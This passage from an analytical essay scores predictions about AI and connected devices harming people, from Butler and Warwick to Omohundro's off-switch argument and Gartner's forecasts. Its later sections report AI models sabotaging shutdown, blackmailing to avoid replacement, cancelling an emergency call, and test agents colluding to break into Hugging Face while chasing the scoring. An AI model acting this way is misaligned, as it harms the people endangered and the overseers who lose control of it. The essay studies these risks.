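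Crash statistics have the same problem, even though US regulators require manufacturers to report crashes. Ford's cars did not send the company direct crash data, such as whether an airbag had opened, so Ford could be unaware of crashes it had to report. The NTSB found large differences between manufacturers in how many incidents they reported and how they learned of them. A company with better data could therefore look more dangerous because it reported more of its crashes.

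Simple totals also give very different events equal weight, so the Cupertino dance counts as much as a death. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) classifies the dance as a realised incident, not just a hazard, and mentions possible burns and blunt injuries. The employee said the only consequence was some spilled sauce.

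This makes the forecast's claim about seriousness harder to judge. People have died in more kinds of AI-related incident since 2016, but the original list already included deaths and a false alarm that could have led to nuclear war. The judgment also depends on what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after an automatic control system pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Many engineers would not call that system AI.

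Failure rates are more informative than failure counts, which tend to rise as a technology spreads. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and reported an 85 per cent lower rate of crashes with serious injuries (2025). Waymo has an interest in that result, and driverless taxis are only one product. But they could have more crashes every year as the fleet grows and still be safer than the drivers they replace. Yampolskiy was right that reported failures would become more frequent, but that would be true of almost any technology that spread this fast, and nobody has shown that AI has become more dangerous per use.

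### Gartner's forecast of "death by AI" claims

Gartner, whose 2021 forecast concerned deaths through industrial equipment, has since predicted that "death by AI" legal claims will exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026 because of inadequate safeguards (Gartner, 2025). That figure appears on the company's own web page, dated 21 October 2025, but the figure is 1,000 in the copy Gartner posted on an Australian press-release site a day later.

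The lower number was probably the original. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, also gives 1,000. Both it and the Australian copy give 22 per cent in a separate forecast about programmable money, where Gartner's page now gives 20. This suggests that somebody revised the page later without changing its date. Gartner (2026) repeated the figure of 2,000 in April, in a press release advising companies to consider AI insurance, but did not mention the lower figure, which readers need to judge the forecast.

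Gartner also doesn't make clear what it is counting. The October release refers to wrongful deaths from AI-related safety failures, and SiliconANGLE's examples range from self-driving car accidents to flawed medical recommendations. Gennaro's *Specialty AI Insurance Emerges as Key Tool to Tamp Down Risk* says the claims blame AI "directly or indirectly" for deaths. A claim could be a lawsuit or a letter to an insurer, and several relatives could bring separate claims over one death. Gartner's releases don't explain how claims are counted or give a running total, and no public register covers such claims worldwide, so outsiders can examine only the cases that become public.

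Most of the publicity has gone to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's suicide. Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, calls hers the first suit to allege bodily injury from using an AI chatbot. By early September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But 30 of them came from teachers and students who survived a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and accused the company of helping the killer and failing to warn the police.

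That leaves somewhat more than 20 suits, not all of which concern a death. Of eight earlier cases described in a court motion, five were wrongful-death claims, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) covers the same three suits. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

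Cars account for more claims of deaths caused by connected devices than any other such device. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla has settled other suits over fatal crashes. Household and humanoid robots have led to few or no such claims so far. In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child in the stomach at a demonstration in Xinjiang, China, but did not seriously injure him (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

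Medical software is the hardest category to count. Wan's case concerns medical advice from a general chatbot, not a product sold to doctors. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off payment for the patients' care. A judge let the case continue mainly as a dispute about the insurance contract. The lawsuit may or may not count as indirectly blaming AI for a death.

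In December 2026 the publicly known claims are far below either of Gartner's figures. Even if all of the 50 or so suits against OpenAI in September had concerned deaths, they would have been about a twentieth of 1,000. Private settlements and cases in countries with little press coverage could add many more, so nobody can prove the forecast wrong. A large total is not absurd, since Moody's mentions more than 2,700 lawsuits over the effects of social media and games on mental health. But those accumulated over years, and Gartner has presented no evidence of a comparable number of deaths.

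Even an accurate total would count accusations, so Gartner's forecast could come true without a court ever finding that AI had killed anyone. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies causing the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in 2025, and blames his misuse of ChatGPT. John Wihbey of Northeastern University says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* that it is not easy to prove how a particular technology harmed a particular person.

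## Predictions that machines will act against people on their own

Some forecasters expect machines for which hurting people would be a way to reach an objective, unlike a car that crashes because it fails to brake for a stationary vehicle. This idea is older than the computer, and even its early versions seldom involved machines that hated people.

### From Butler's letter to Warwick's human farms

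In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (The Press, 1863), applied Darwin's new theory to machinery. Butler argued that people's choices about which machines to build and improve do for machines what natural selection does for animals. He expected engineers to keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would serve machines as intellect had served humans. People would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly, because they would still need them for feeding, repairs and building new machines.

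In his letter, Butler called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that anyone who said this was impossible had proved that human servitude had already begun. The letter was at least partly a joke, and it gave no date beyond "the course of ages". But the worry about machines that people depend on too much to switch off has been part of the argument ever since.

The American science-fiction writer Murray Leinster imagined such a machine in the home in *A Logic Named Joe* (1946). Families in the story own "logics", terminals with a screen and keys that draw on a shared store of information. A tiny manufacturing defect gives one of them, Joe, the ambition to be as useful as possible, and soon every logic will tell anyone who asks how to rob a bank or get away with murder. The engineers are afraid to shut down the network because everything depends on it, so a repairman has to find Joe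 and unplug him. Joe has nothing against humans, and because he cannot move anything, a person still has to commit each crime.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". The question set no date, so nobody can check these answers against events. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and the respondents divided roughly equally between expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that. The 20-year prediction had failed by 1992.

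Michie had also met nine colleagues from research and industry at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. They expected separate computer networks for electricity, sewage, traffic, banking and hospitals to merge and eventually make their own decisions. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group suggested auditing computer programs and writing other programs to explain them. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a 2023 history of the meeting, argues that the participants were disingenuous when they called it too early to speculate about the effects of their research, because they were worried about their funding. Respondents to the poll worked in the same field and may have had the same reason to play down the risk.

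In 1995 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would be doing all the work by 2040. In a passage that Elon University has collected, his interviewer asked whether the robots might look for loopholes in their instructions, as businesses do with regulations.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, told readers of *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) to prepare for slavery and "human farms". He argued that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength or speed, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. A network with no means of affecting the physical world could take over only things like banking and trade, but Warwick asked what could happen if armed forces put intelligent networks in charge of missiles and aircraft. The side with the most intelligent system would win, and switching that system off would leave its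 owners vulnerable. Nobody could switch off the internet either, because people depended on it too heavily. According to the publisher's blurb for his book *March of the Machines* (1997), robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years, between 2007 and 2047.

His later dates were similar. Sharon Marshall reported in the magazine Computing his prediction that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a mailing list post, quotes a passage from his 1998 book that imagines machines keeping many humans as general labourers in 2050.

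The committee of Britain's largest AI society objected when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children. Colton (2000) wrote on the committee's behalf in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, and compared such forecasters to astrologers. The committee preferred not to make long-term predictions, which left it with little to say about whether Warwick was wrong. The weakest step in Warwick's reasoning is the inference from intelligence to domination. Humans rule other animals partly because humans want food, land and safety, and Warwick's article does not explain why a machine would want anything.

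### Musk's ten years and Ng's hundreds

In November 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted a comment about AI on Edge.org, a website for essays on science. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he had meant it to be private. The surviving copies differ slightly. In SlashGear's copy, Musk refers to "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. In the copy in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, he refers to "artificial intelligence" and says he doesn't mean narrow AI.

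Musk's comment was about "digital superintelligences" and whether companies could stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". It did not mention robots, although Business Insider's headline said that killer robots would arrive within five years. Musk had given a more physical example at a recent conference, where he imagined anti-spam software concluding that the best way to remove spam was to remove humans.

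The ten-year period he gave ended in November 2024. No superintelligence had escaped by then, because none existed. Since he forecast a "risk" of "something seriously dangerous", someone defending the forecast could still find an event that fits.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known opposing forecast a few months later. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub republished on 27 February 2015, he said an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and added "I don't know". He compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Stanford News (2019) quotes him giving the same range for general intelligence.

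Ng based his long estimate on translation software, which was trained on far more text than any human could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. New methods arrived within years, and machine translation improved enormously within a decade. His evidence was sound in 2015, but it could not support a forecast of hundreds of years. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov was even more confident, predicting that no machine would ever beat him, but one did eight years later.

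Ng was also addressing a different danger from the one many of the worried researchers feared. He said he saw no path for software to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think AI was on the way to consciousness. Someone could agree with him on both points and still worry about software that caused harm without being evil or conscious. Not everyone who worried shared Musk's timetable, either. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, wrote that concern about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon.

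### Why malice may be the wrong thing to fear

The modern argument comes mainly from two Americans, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this argument, software comes to pursue goals that differ from what people want. Harming people then becomes an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve its other goals. The software gains control of actuators, and people fail to stop it.

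In a 2006 draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place. That method works on other humans because their brains are similar. An AI might be indifferent to people and still use the atoms in their bodies for something else, much as a builder might destroy an ants' nest without disliking ants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for years of unpaid work, although it would support their conclusion that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. They do so in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web page for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

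Yudkowsky used the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for a related mistake, which is to assume that a superintelligent machine will build an enormous cheesecake because it could. Anyone who predicts harm therefore has to explain how a machine could cause it and also why it would, which is what the premises about goals are meant to explain.

People who disagree only moderately about each of the argument's five premises can reach very different forecasts. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 3 per cent.

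### Software that pursues goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or internal design. He expected powerful AI to become more consistent in pursuing goals because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, a person might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay a dollar for each move to a city they prefer, they will spend three dollars to end up where they began, and would be willing to do it again.

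According to a theorem in economics, a system can avoid such losses by giving every outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the action with the highest average utility, where each outcome is weighted by the probability that the action will lead to it. Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies before anyone exploited them, and would end up choosing actions this way.

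The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the theorem proves much less than people think. It does not specify which outcomes have value, and any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, maximises some utility function. A system could therefore satisfy the theorem without planning ahead. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence leads to long-term goals by logic alone.

But companies can also give AI goals because customers want them to. Software that completes a long project unsupervised is worth more than software that answers one question, so companies train AI agents to keep working towards a result when their first attempt fails. An AI doesn't need to be conscious to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, had no passion for chess but still found the winning moves.

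*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, treats Omohundro's argument as one about the kind of AI that already exists. But Omohundro was describing "sufficiently powerful" systems, though he thought every design at the 2008 conference where he spoke would become dangerous if it improved enough.

### Goals that differ from ours

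Yudkowsky supported this premise by pointing to the variety of possible minds. All humans share a brain design that evolution produced, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If intelligence can serve almost any goal, intelligence alone will not make a machine kind. Some critics agree, including the economist Caplan (2016), who replied to Yudkowsky's premises one by one and accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice".

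Engineers train an AI on an enormous amount of human writing, reward it for answers that people like and discard versions that behave badly, so they are not picking it at random from all possible minds. Language models also seem to understand ordinary requests quite well, which makes old stories about machines that take a wish too literally less convincing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable AI will know exactly what its operators meant but may not care. Training rewards what a system does, and different aims could produce the same good behaviour. In 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins in its memory. If its designers want it to win games but tell it to make the count as large as possible, it has no reason to play chess, because it can just increase the number.

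This premise is probably true to some extent of every AI system, since nobody can write down everything people want. The size of the gap between what a system does and what people want matters more. For example, a robot vacuum that leaves dust under the sofa because its sensor cannot detect it there does not do quite what its owner wants, but it puts nobody in danger.

### A chess robot and its off switch

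Omohundro (2008) predicted that, unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later restated the argument about switching off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016). A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on.

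Suppose the robot calculates that it will win 10,000 more games if it stays on and none if somebody switches it off. An attempt to block the switch has only a 1 per cent chance of success and would take as much time as five games. On average, the attempt would gain 100 wins for the time of five games, so the robot makes it. The calculation doesn't include the person at the switch. Adding that person's safety would change the result only if the designers gave it enough weight.

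The obvious weakness is the figure of 10,000 games. A robot told to play one game, or to play until its owner tells it to stop, has little or nothing to gain by resisting. The calculation also omits what happens if the robot resists and fails. People would probably destroy a robot that fought them, so a weak robot might win more games by cooperating.

Omohundro's defenders can answer that people want machines for open-ended jobs, such as running a company or protecting a building, and that a machine with a limited task may still gain from making sure it has finished. Designers can try to make a system indifferent to being switched off, but Soares, Yudkowsky and others examined several ways of doing so mathematically in a 2015 paper and found none fully satisfactory. A robot that cooperates only because it is weak may stop cooperating when it gets stronger.

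The reasoning is sound for a system that maximises an open-ended goal, but it does not show that any particular AI is such a system. Omohundro's prediction applies unless designers take special precautions, so it is also a warning to them. He gave no date for it.

### From software to motors

The step from software to actuators concerns household objects most directly. People keep making this step easier by connecting heaters, locks and vehicles to networks and letting AI assistants operate them. An AI with a harmful goal would not need to break into a device it already had permission to control.

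But a device such as a thermostat does not become more powerful because an AI controls it. Yudkowsky also imagined a superintelligence that would design molecular-scale machines and not bother with robot armies. If he is right about how a very powerful AI would act, it would not need household devices.

A less powerful system would have to use whatever it could reach, which might include cars, medical pumps or a household robot. It could also pay or persuade people to do physical work. On this view, the premise is still plausible, but the connected home plays a smaller part than it usually does in films. The home matters most for AI systems of middling ability, which can form a harmful plan but still depend on equipment that people have already installed.

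### Whether people could stop it

Roboticists used to tell nervous visitors that they could always unplug the machine. Omohundro objected that this ignored how the robot itself would reason about being unplugged, and he expected an intelligent system to treat barriers as "problems to solve". Butler, Leinster and Warwick pointed to a different obstacle, that people may rely on a machine too heavily to switch it off.

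People still have considerable advantages over machines. Companies routinely shut down servers that customers depend on, as Nest did with its smart-home hub. Powerful AI needs data centres, which need electricity and engineers. Early systems will probably misbehave clumsily before later ones can do so skilfully, which gives people time to learn. Warwick's critics pointed out that humans could use other machines against a rebellious one.

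A pessimist's best answer is that warnings help only if somebody acts on them. A company that switches off its best system loses money to a competitor that keeps its own running. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well until it could no longer be switched off, leaving no clumsy early attempt to learn from. This is hard to test, because a safe system and one waiting for its chance would both behave well. Researchers can tell them apart only by finding out what a system does when the evidence available to it suggests that nobody is watching.

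### An extinction nobody intends

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, without assuming that a machine chooses to do harm. In one scenario, with events dated 2026 and 2027, everyone dies although nobody intends it. Critch and Tsimerman present such events as possible but avoidable.

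Critch described a similar process in 2021. In his scenario, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies trade more and more with each other. Each does its own job well, but together they use up or damage things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people notice, any company that stopped would be replaced by another.

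By the definition used here, an outcome like this might not involve a hostile device. It resembles a fault in a very large system, like the unpredictable behaviour Schneier expected from his world-sized robot. Designers could not rule it out by giving each machine a harmless goal, because the harm comes from the machines' combined effect. A stronger objection is that governments have often restricted industries that polluted water or land, and people who were running out of food would have a very strong reason to intervene. Critch would have to show that automation could advance too quickly for them to stop it.

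The scenario's dates are of limited use for testing it, because a story about extinction has to begin with something ordinary, such as businesses handing more work to AI in 2026. Businesses have done that, but they would also have done it if no disaster were coming. Only the later, stranger stages could distinguish this scenario from a harmless future.

### Tests with robots and homes

Researchers have started to put language models in charge of robots, and the first results were not very threatening. In October 2025 the AI testing company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, in which language models controlled a robot vacuum and had to help deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 95 per cent for humans using the same robot, though later models may well do better. In one run the robot could not dock to recharge, and the model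 wrote pages of funny, slightly disturbing text about an existential crisis but took no hostile action.

Andon Labs then tested whether a nearly flat battery could lead a model to break rules. The researchers offered a charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. One model sent a picture, but it was so blurred that the model may not have recognised what it showed. Another refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

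Palisade Research, an American group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, tested Omohundro's prediction about the off switch more directly. In an experiment published in early 2026, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, and a person pressed a button to shut the robot down. The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Nobody had told it to protect itself, but completing the patrol required staying on, as in Omohundro's chess example.

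The wording of instructions seems to matter a lot. In Palisade's 2025 tests without a robot, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. That is still too many for someone who wants a machine to stop, but a survival drive strong enough to override everything else would hardly have given way to one sentence. The models may have learned in training that finishing the task matters more than almost anything else. That explanation makes them seem less hostile, but it doesn't solve the problem of a robot dog that keeps walking when someone tries to shut it down.

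*Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, tested models from several companies as assistants in an imaginary firm. In one test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the building's automatic call to the emergency services. A majority of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs. The building's safety system existed only in text. The scenario was extremely contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position.

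Models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. In a related test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where its reasoning treated it as a test. Blackmail was more common when the model seemed to take the situation as real, which is a reason to take the results more seriously, but written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

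Some of the dangerous behaviour found in tests comes from obedience. *SafeAgentBench*, a set of 750 household tasks in a simulated home, includes many orders that would cause hazards such as fires. Even the most cautious system tested refused only 10 per cent of the detailed dangerous orders. A robot that sets fire to a kitchen on someone's orders is serving that person's aim, so a low refusal rate does not support predictions that machines will have aims of their own. It does suggest that these systems had little sense of danger that would stop them from causing harm if they did acquire such aims.

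### AI agents in other people's computers

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test entered real computer systems without permission. In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

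Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

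These events support the premise about pursuing goals more than any experiment with a robot vacuum does. The OpenAI agents worked towards a result for days and used means that their operators had not approved. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot with its count of wins. The incident is also relevant to the premise that a machine's goals can differ from those of the people who set them, because OpenAI wanted to measure ability and the agents focused on the measurement itself.

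It is also evidence for harm as a means to another goal. Hugging Face was useful to the agents, and nobody has produced evidence that they were hostile to the company. But these were tests of hacking, so the agents were already trying to break into something. If a program attacks the wrong target because the test was badly built, the attack is partly a malfunction. This explanation is more plausible for Anthropic's cases, where a model could have mistaken a real organisation for part of the exercise. It is less convincing for the agents at Hugging Face, because so many of them cooperated through a channel they were not supposed to have. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the test with a different scoring method, or with none, and seeing whether the agents still left the area they were meant to stay in.

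The evidence on whether people could stop such systems is mixed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. People could therefore intervene, but they were slow to notice that they needed to, and a system trying to cause serious physical damage could have done a great deal in that week.

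The incidents provide no evidence that AI agents will use actuators to hurt people. The agents entered computers, and the published accounts describe no physical injury or attempt to operate machinery. No household device appears to have been involved.

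## How researchers have scored these forecasts

The ten-year period in Elon Musk's forecast ended in November 2024. Twenty months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Musk never defined the "seriously dangerous" event he predicted, so there is no way to settle whether this was it. A defender could say the forecast came true slightly late, and a critic could reply that nobody was hurt and that the agents were not superintelligent. Most predictions about hostile devices have the same defect. Researchers have developed ways to score forecasts, but they have mainly studied predictions about when human-level AI would arrive and about cyberattacks on infrastructure. Nobody appears to have published a systematic score for predictions of harm from household devices.

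### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To score a forecast, a judge needs to know what event would make it true, who or what must cause the event, how much harm is enough, and the deadline. The judge also needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. IID supplied an event (murder), an agent (criminals) and a rough date. A scorable version could say that by 31 December 2014 somebody will have deliberately killed a chosen person by taking control of a connected device without permission, and that by 31 December 2017 a court, coroner or police force will have publicly said so.

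The phrase "without permission" excludes a nurse who already has the drip's password, and "deliberately" excludes a bad software update. The three extra years give investigators more time, but may still be too short for a verdict. Richard Dabate was convicted more than six years after his wife's death. The drawback of requiring an official finding is that an undetected murder no longer counts.

Thresholds of harm are easiest to set for deaths and money. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the probability that various AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The examples of catastrophic harm include more than one million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage, which a judge could check, and the collapse of democratic norms, about which judges may well disagree. The estimates assume that companies and governments add no new safeguards,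 so they will be hard to score if safeguards improve.

When a prediction doesn't specify what would make it true, a scorer can try to supply a criterion afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend extracting the falsifiable part of a prediction, even if the forecaster might object to the result. They warn scorers against using this method to weaken arguments they dislike or strengthen ones they like. The criterion can decide the outcome. For example, the attack on Lviv's heating can make Gartner's "harm or kill" forecast true only if "harm" covers more than physical injury.

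The table applies these tests to the dated predictions about hostile devices and dangerous AI, and to a few about when human-level AI would arrive. It leaves out fiction and claims with no date, such as Jeff Williams's certainty that the Internet of Things would kill someone.

| Who | When made | Claim | Deadline | Can it be resolved? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists in Michie's poll | By 1973 | Human-level AI in 20 years (about a third) or 50 years (another third) | About 1992 and 2022 | Mostly | Both dates passed without it |
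| Hans Moravec | 1995 | Robots do all the work | 2040 | Yes, if "all" is literal | Not due |
| Kevin Warwick's publisher | 1997 | Robots have the brain power of cats | 2002 | No agreed measure | Not met on any ordinary reading |
| Kevin Warwick's publisher | 1997 | Robots are more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 | No agreed measure | Final date not reached |
| Kevin Warwick | Late 1990s | Humans could be at the mercy of computers | 2050 | No, because of "could" | Not due |
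| National Intelligence Council | 2008 | Malicious software might make everyday devices "fail or spy" | 2025 | No, a scenario without a probability | Both have happened to some devices |
| Cory Doctorow | 2011 | A "century-long conflict" over control of computers | About 2111 | Hardly | Not due |
| IID | December 2012 | Murder through a connected device | Before or during 2014 | Partly | No confirmed case |
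| IID | December 2013 | First "public case of murder" by device | End of 2014 | Yes | False |
| Rod Rasmussen of IID | October 2014 | The same murder, a few years late | About 2019 | Loosely | No confirmed case |
| Elon Musk | November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI | November 2024 | No | No superintelligence existed by then |
| Andrew Ng | February 2015 | Evil AI might be hundreds of years away | 2215 or later | No, because of "might" | Not due |
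| Robert X. Cringely | For 2016 | A breach of devices destroys property and possibly costs lives | End of 2016 | Property yes, lives no | Huge botnet attack, no confirmed destruction |
| Bruce Schneier | June 2016 | People start choosing what to disconnect | Within a few years | Loosely | Number of devices kept growing |
| 84.5 per cent of experts asked by Pew and Elon | Summer 2016 | Attacks will not make significant numbers disconnect | Summer 2026 | Fairly well | Right |
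| Mikko Hyppönen | July 2017 | A country at war could set fire to every enemy home | 2038 | No, a conditional warning | Not due, no known attempt |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | 2018 | AI suitable for home robots could appear | 2024 at the earliest | No, an earliest date | Most home robots are still vacuums and mowers |
| Gartner | July 2021 | Attackers harm or kill people through industrial equipment | 2025 | Killing yes, harm loosely | No confirmed killing, harm arguable |
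| Gartner | July 2021 | Fatal attacks cost over $50 billion | 2023 | Yes | False on the public evidence |
| Critch and Tsimerman | 2025 | Events that could lead to an unintended extinction | 2026 and 2027 | No, offered as a possibility | Only the ordinary early stages have happened |
| Gartner | October 2025 | Over 2,000 "death by AI" claims (1,000 in another copy) | End of 2026 | No, nobody keeps a count | Known claims far below either figure |

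Among the predictions whose dates have passed, only the majority view in the Pew and Elon canvass was clearly right. It deserves limited credit, because forecasts that people will carry on as before are usually right. IID's forecast of a public murder and Gartner's $50 billion forecast failed partly because they were specific enough to be proved wrong. Several others were harder to prove wrong because they used words such as "could", "risk" and "possibly".

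### What a probability would have added

If a forecast includes a date, a judge can mark it true or false, but that mark does not reflect how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score accounts for both the outcome and the forecaster's confidence. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

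Suppose someone had forecast a 90 per cent chance of a murder by device in 2014. No such murder was confirmed, so the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who gave it 10 per cent scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and someone who said 50 per cent scores 0.25. IID gave no probability, so it has no Brier score. A judge who assigned it 90 per cent because its press release sounded confident would be scoring a probability that IID never gave.

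Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts and so discourages exaggeration, but only if someone scores them. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A company that privately believed in a 10 per cent chance would expect a score of 0.09 if it said so and 0.73 if it announced 90 per cent.

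The Brier score is less useful for rare events. In a year without a murder, a forecaster who gave a 1 per cent chance of one scores 0.0001, and a forecaster who gave 5 per cent scores 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, even though the second forecaster thinks the danger is five times as great. It could take decades of results to show whose estimate is better.

It also gives no credit for near misses. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who confidently expects an event by 7 July and gets a bad score when it happens on 14 July. To address this, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, which gave a probability for every date. A curve could also have been used to test Rasmussen's suggestion in October 2014 that the murder might come a few years late. The chance of a murder by 2019 cannot be lower than the chance of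 one by 2014, so a forecaster who was confident about 2014 would have scored at least as badly on the later date.

### What 14 years without a confirmed murder show

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, showed in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that observation can verify a claim that something will happen but cannot falsify it unless the claim names a period of time. For example, he had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but somebody could still insist that a criminal would guess it one day.

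One successful hack refutes a manufacturer's claim that its pacemaker is secure, but nothing can refute a critic's claim that it is insecure, because nobody can observe that an attack will never come. Herley concluded that security advice tends to pile up, since each new attack can justify another precaution and no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary.

He also distinguished between what attackers can do and what they will do. A popular textbook claimed that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can", and people often defend this assumption by pointing out that many computer attacks cost almost nothing. That defence is reasonable when the attacker wants to add another camera to a botnet, but much weaker for murder. IID's forecast depended on this step from "can" to "will".

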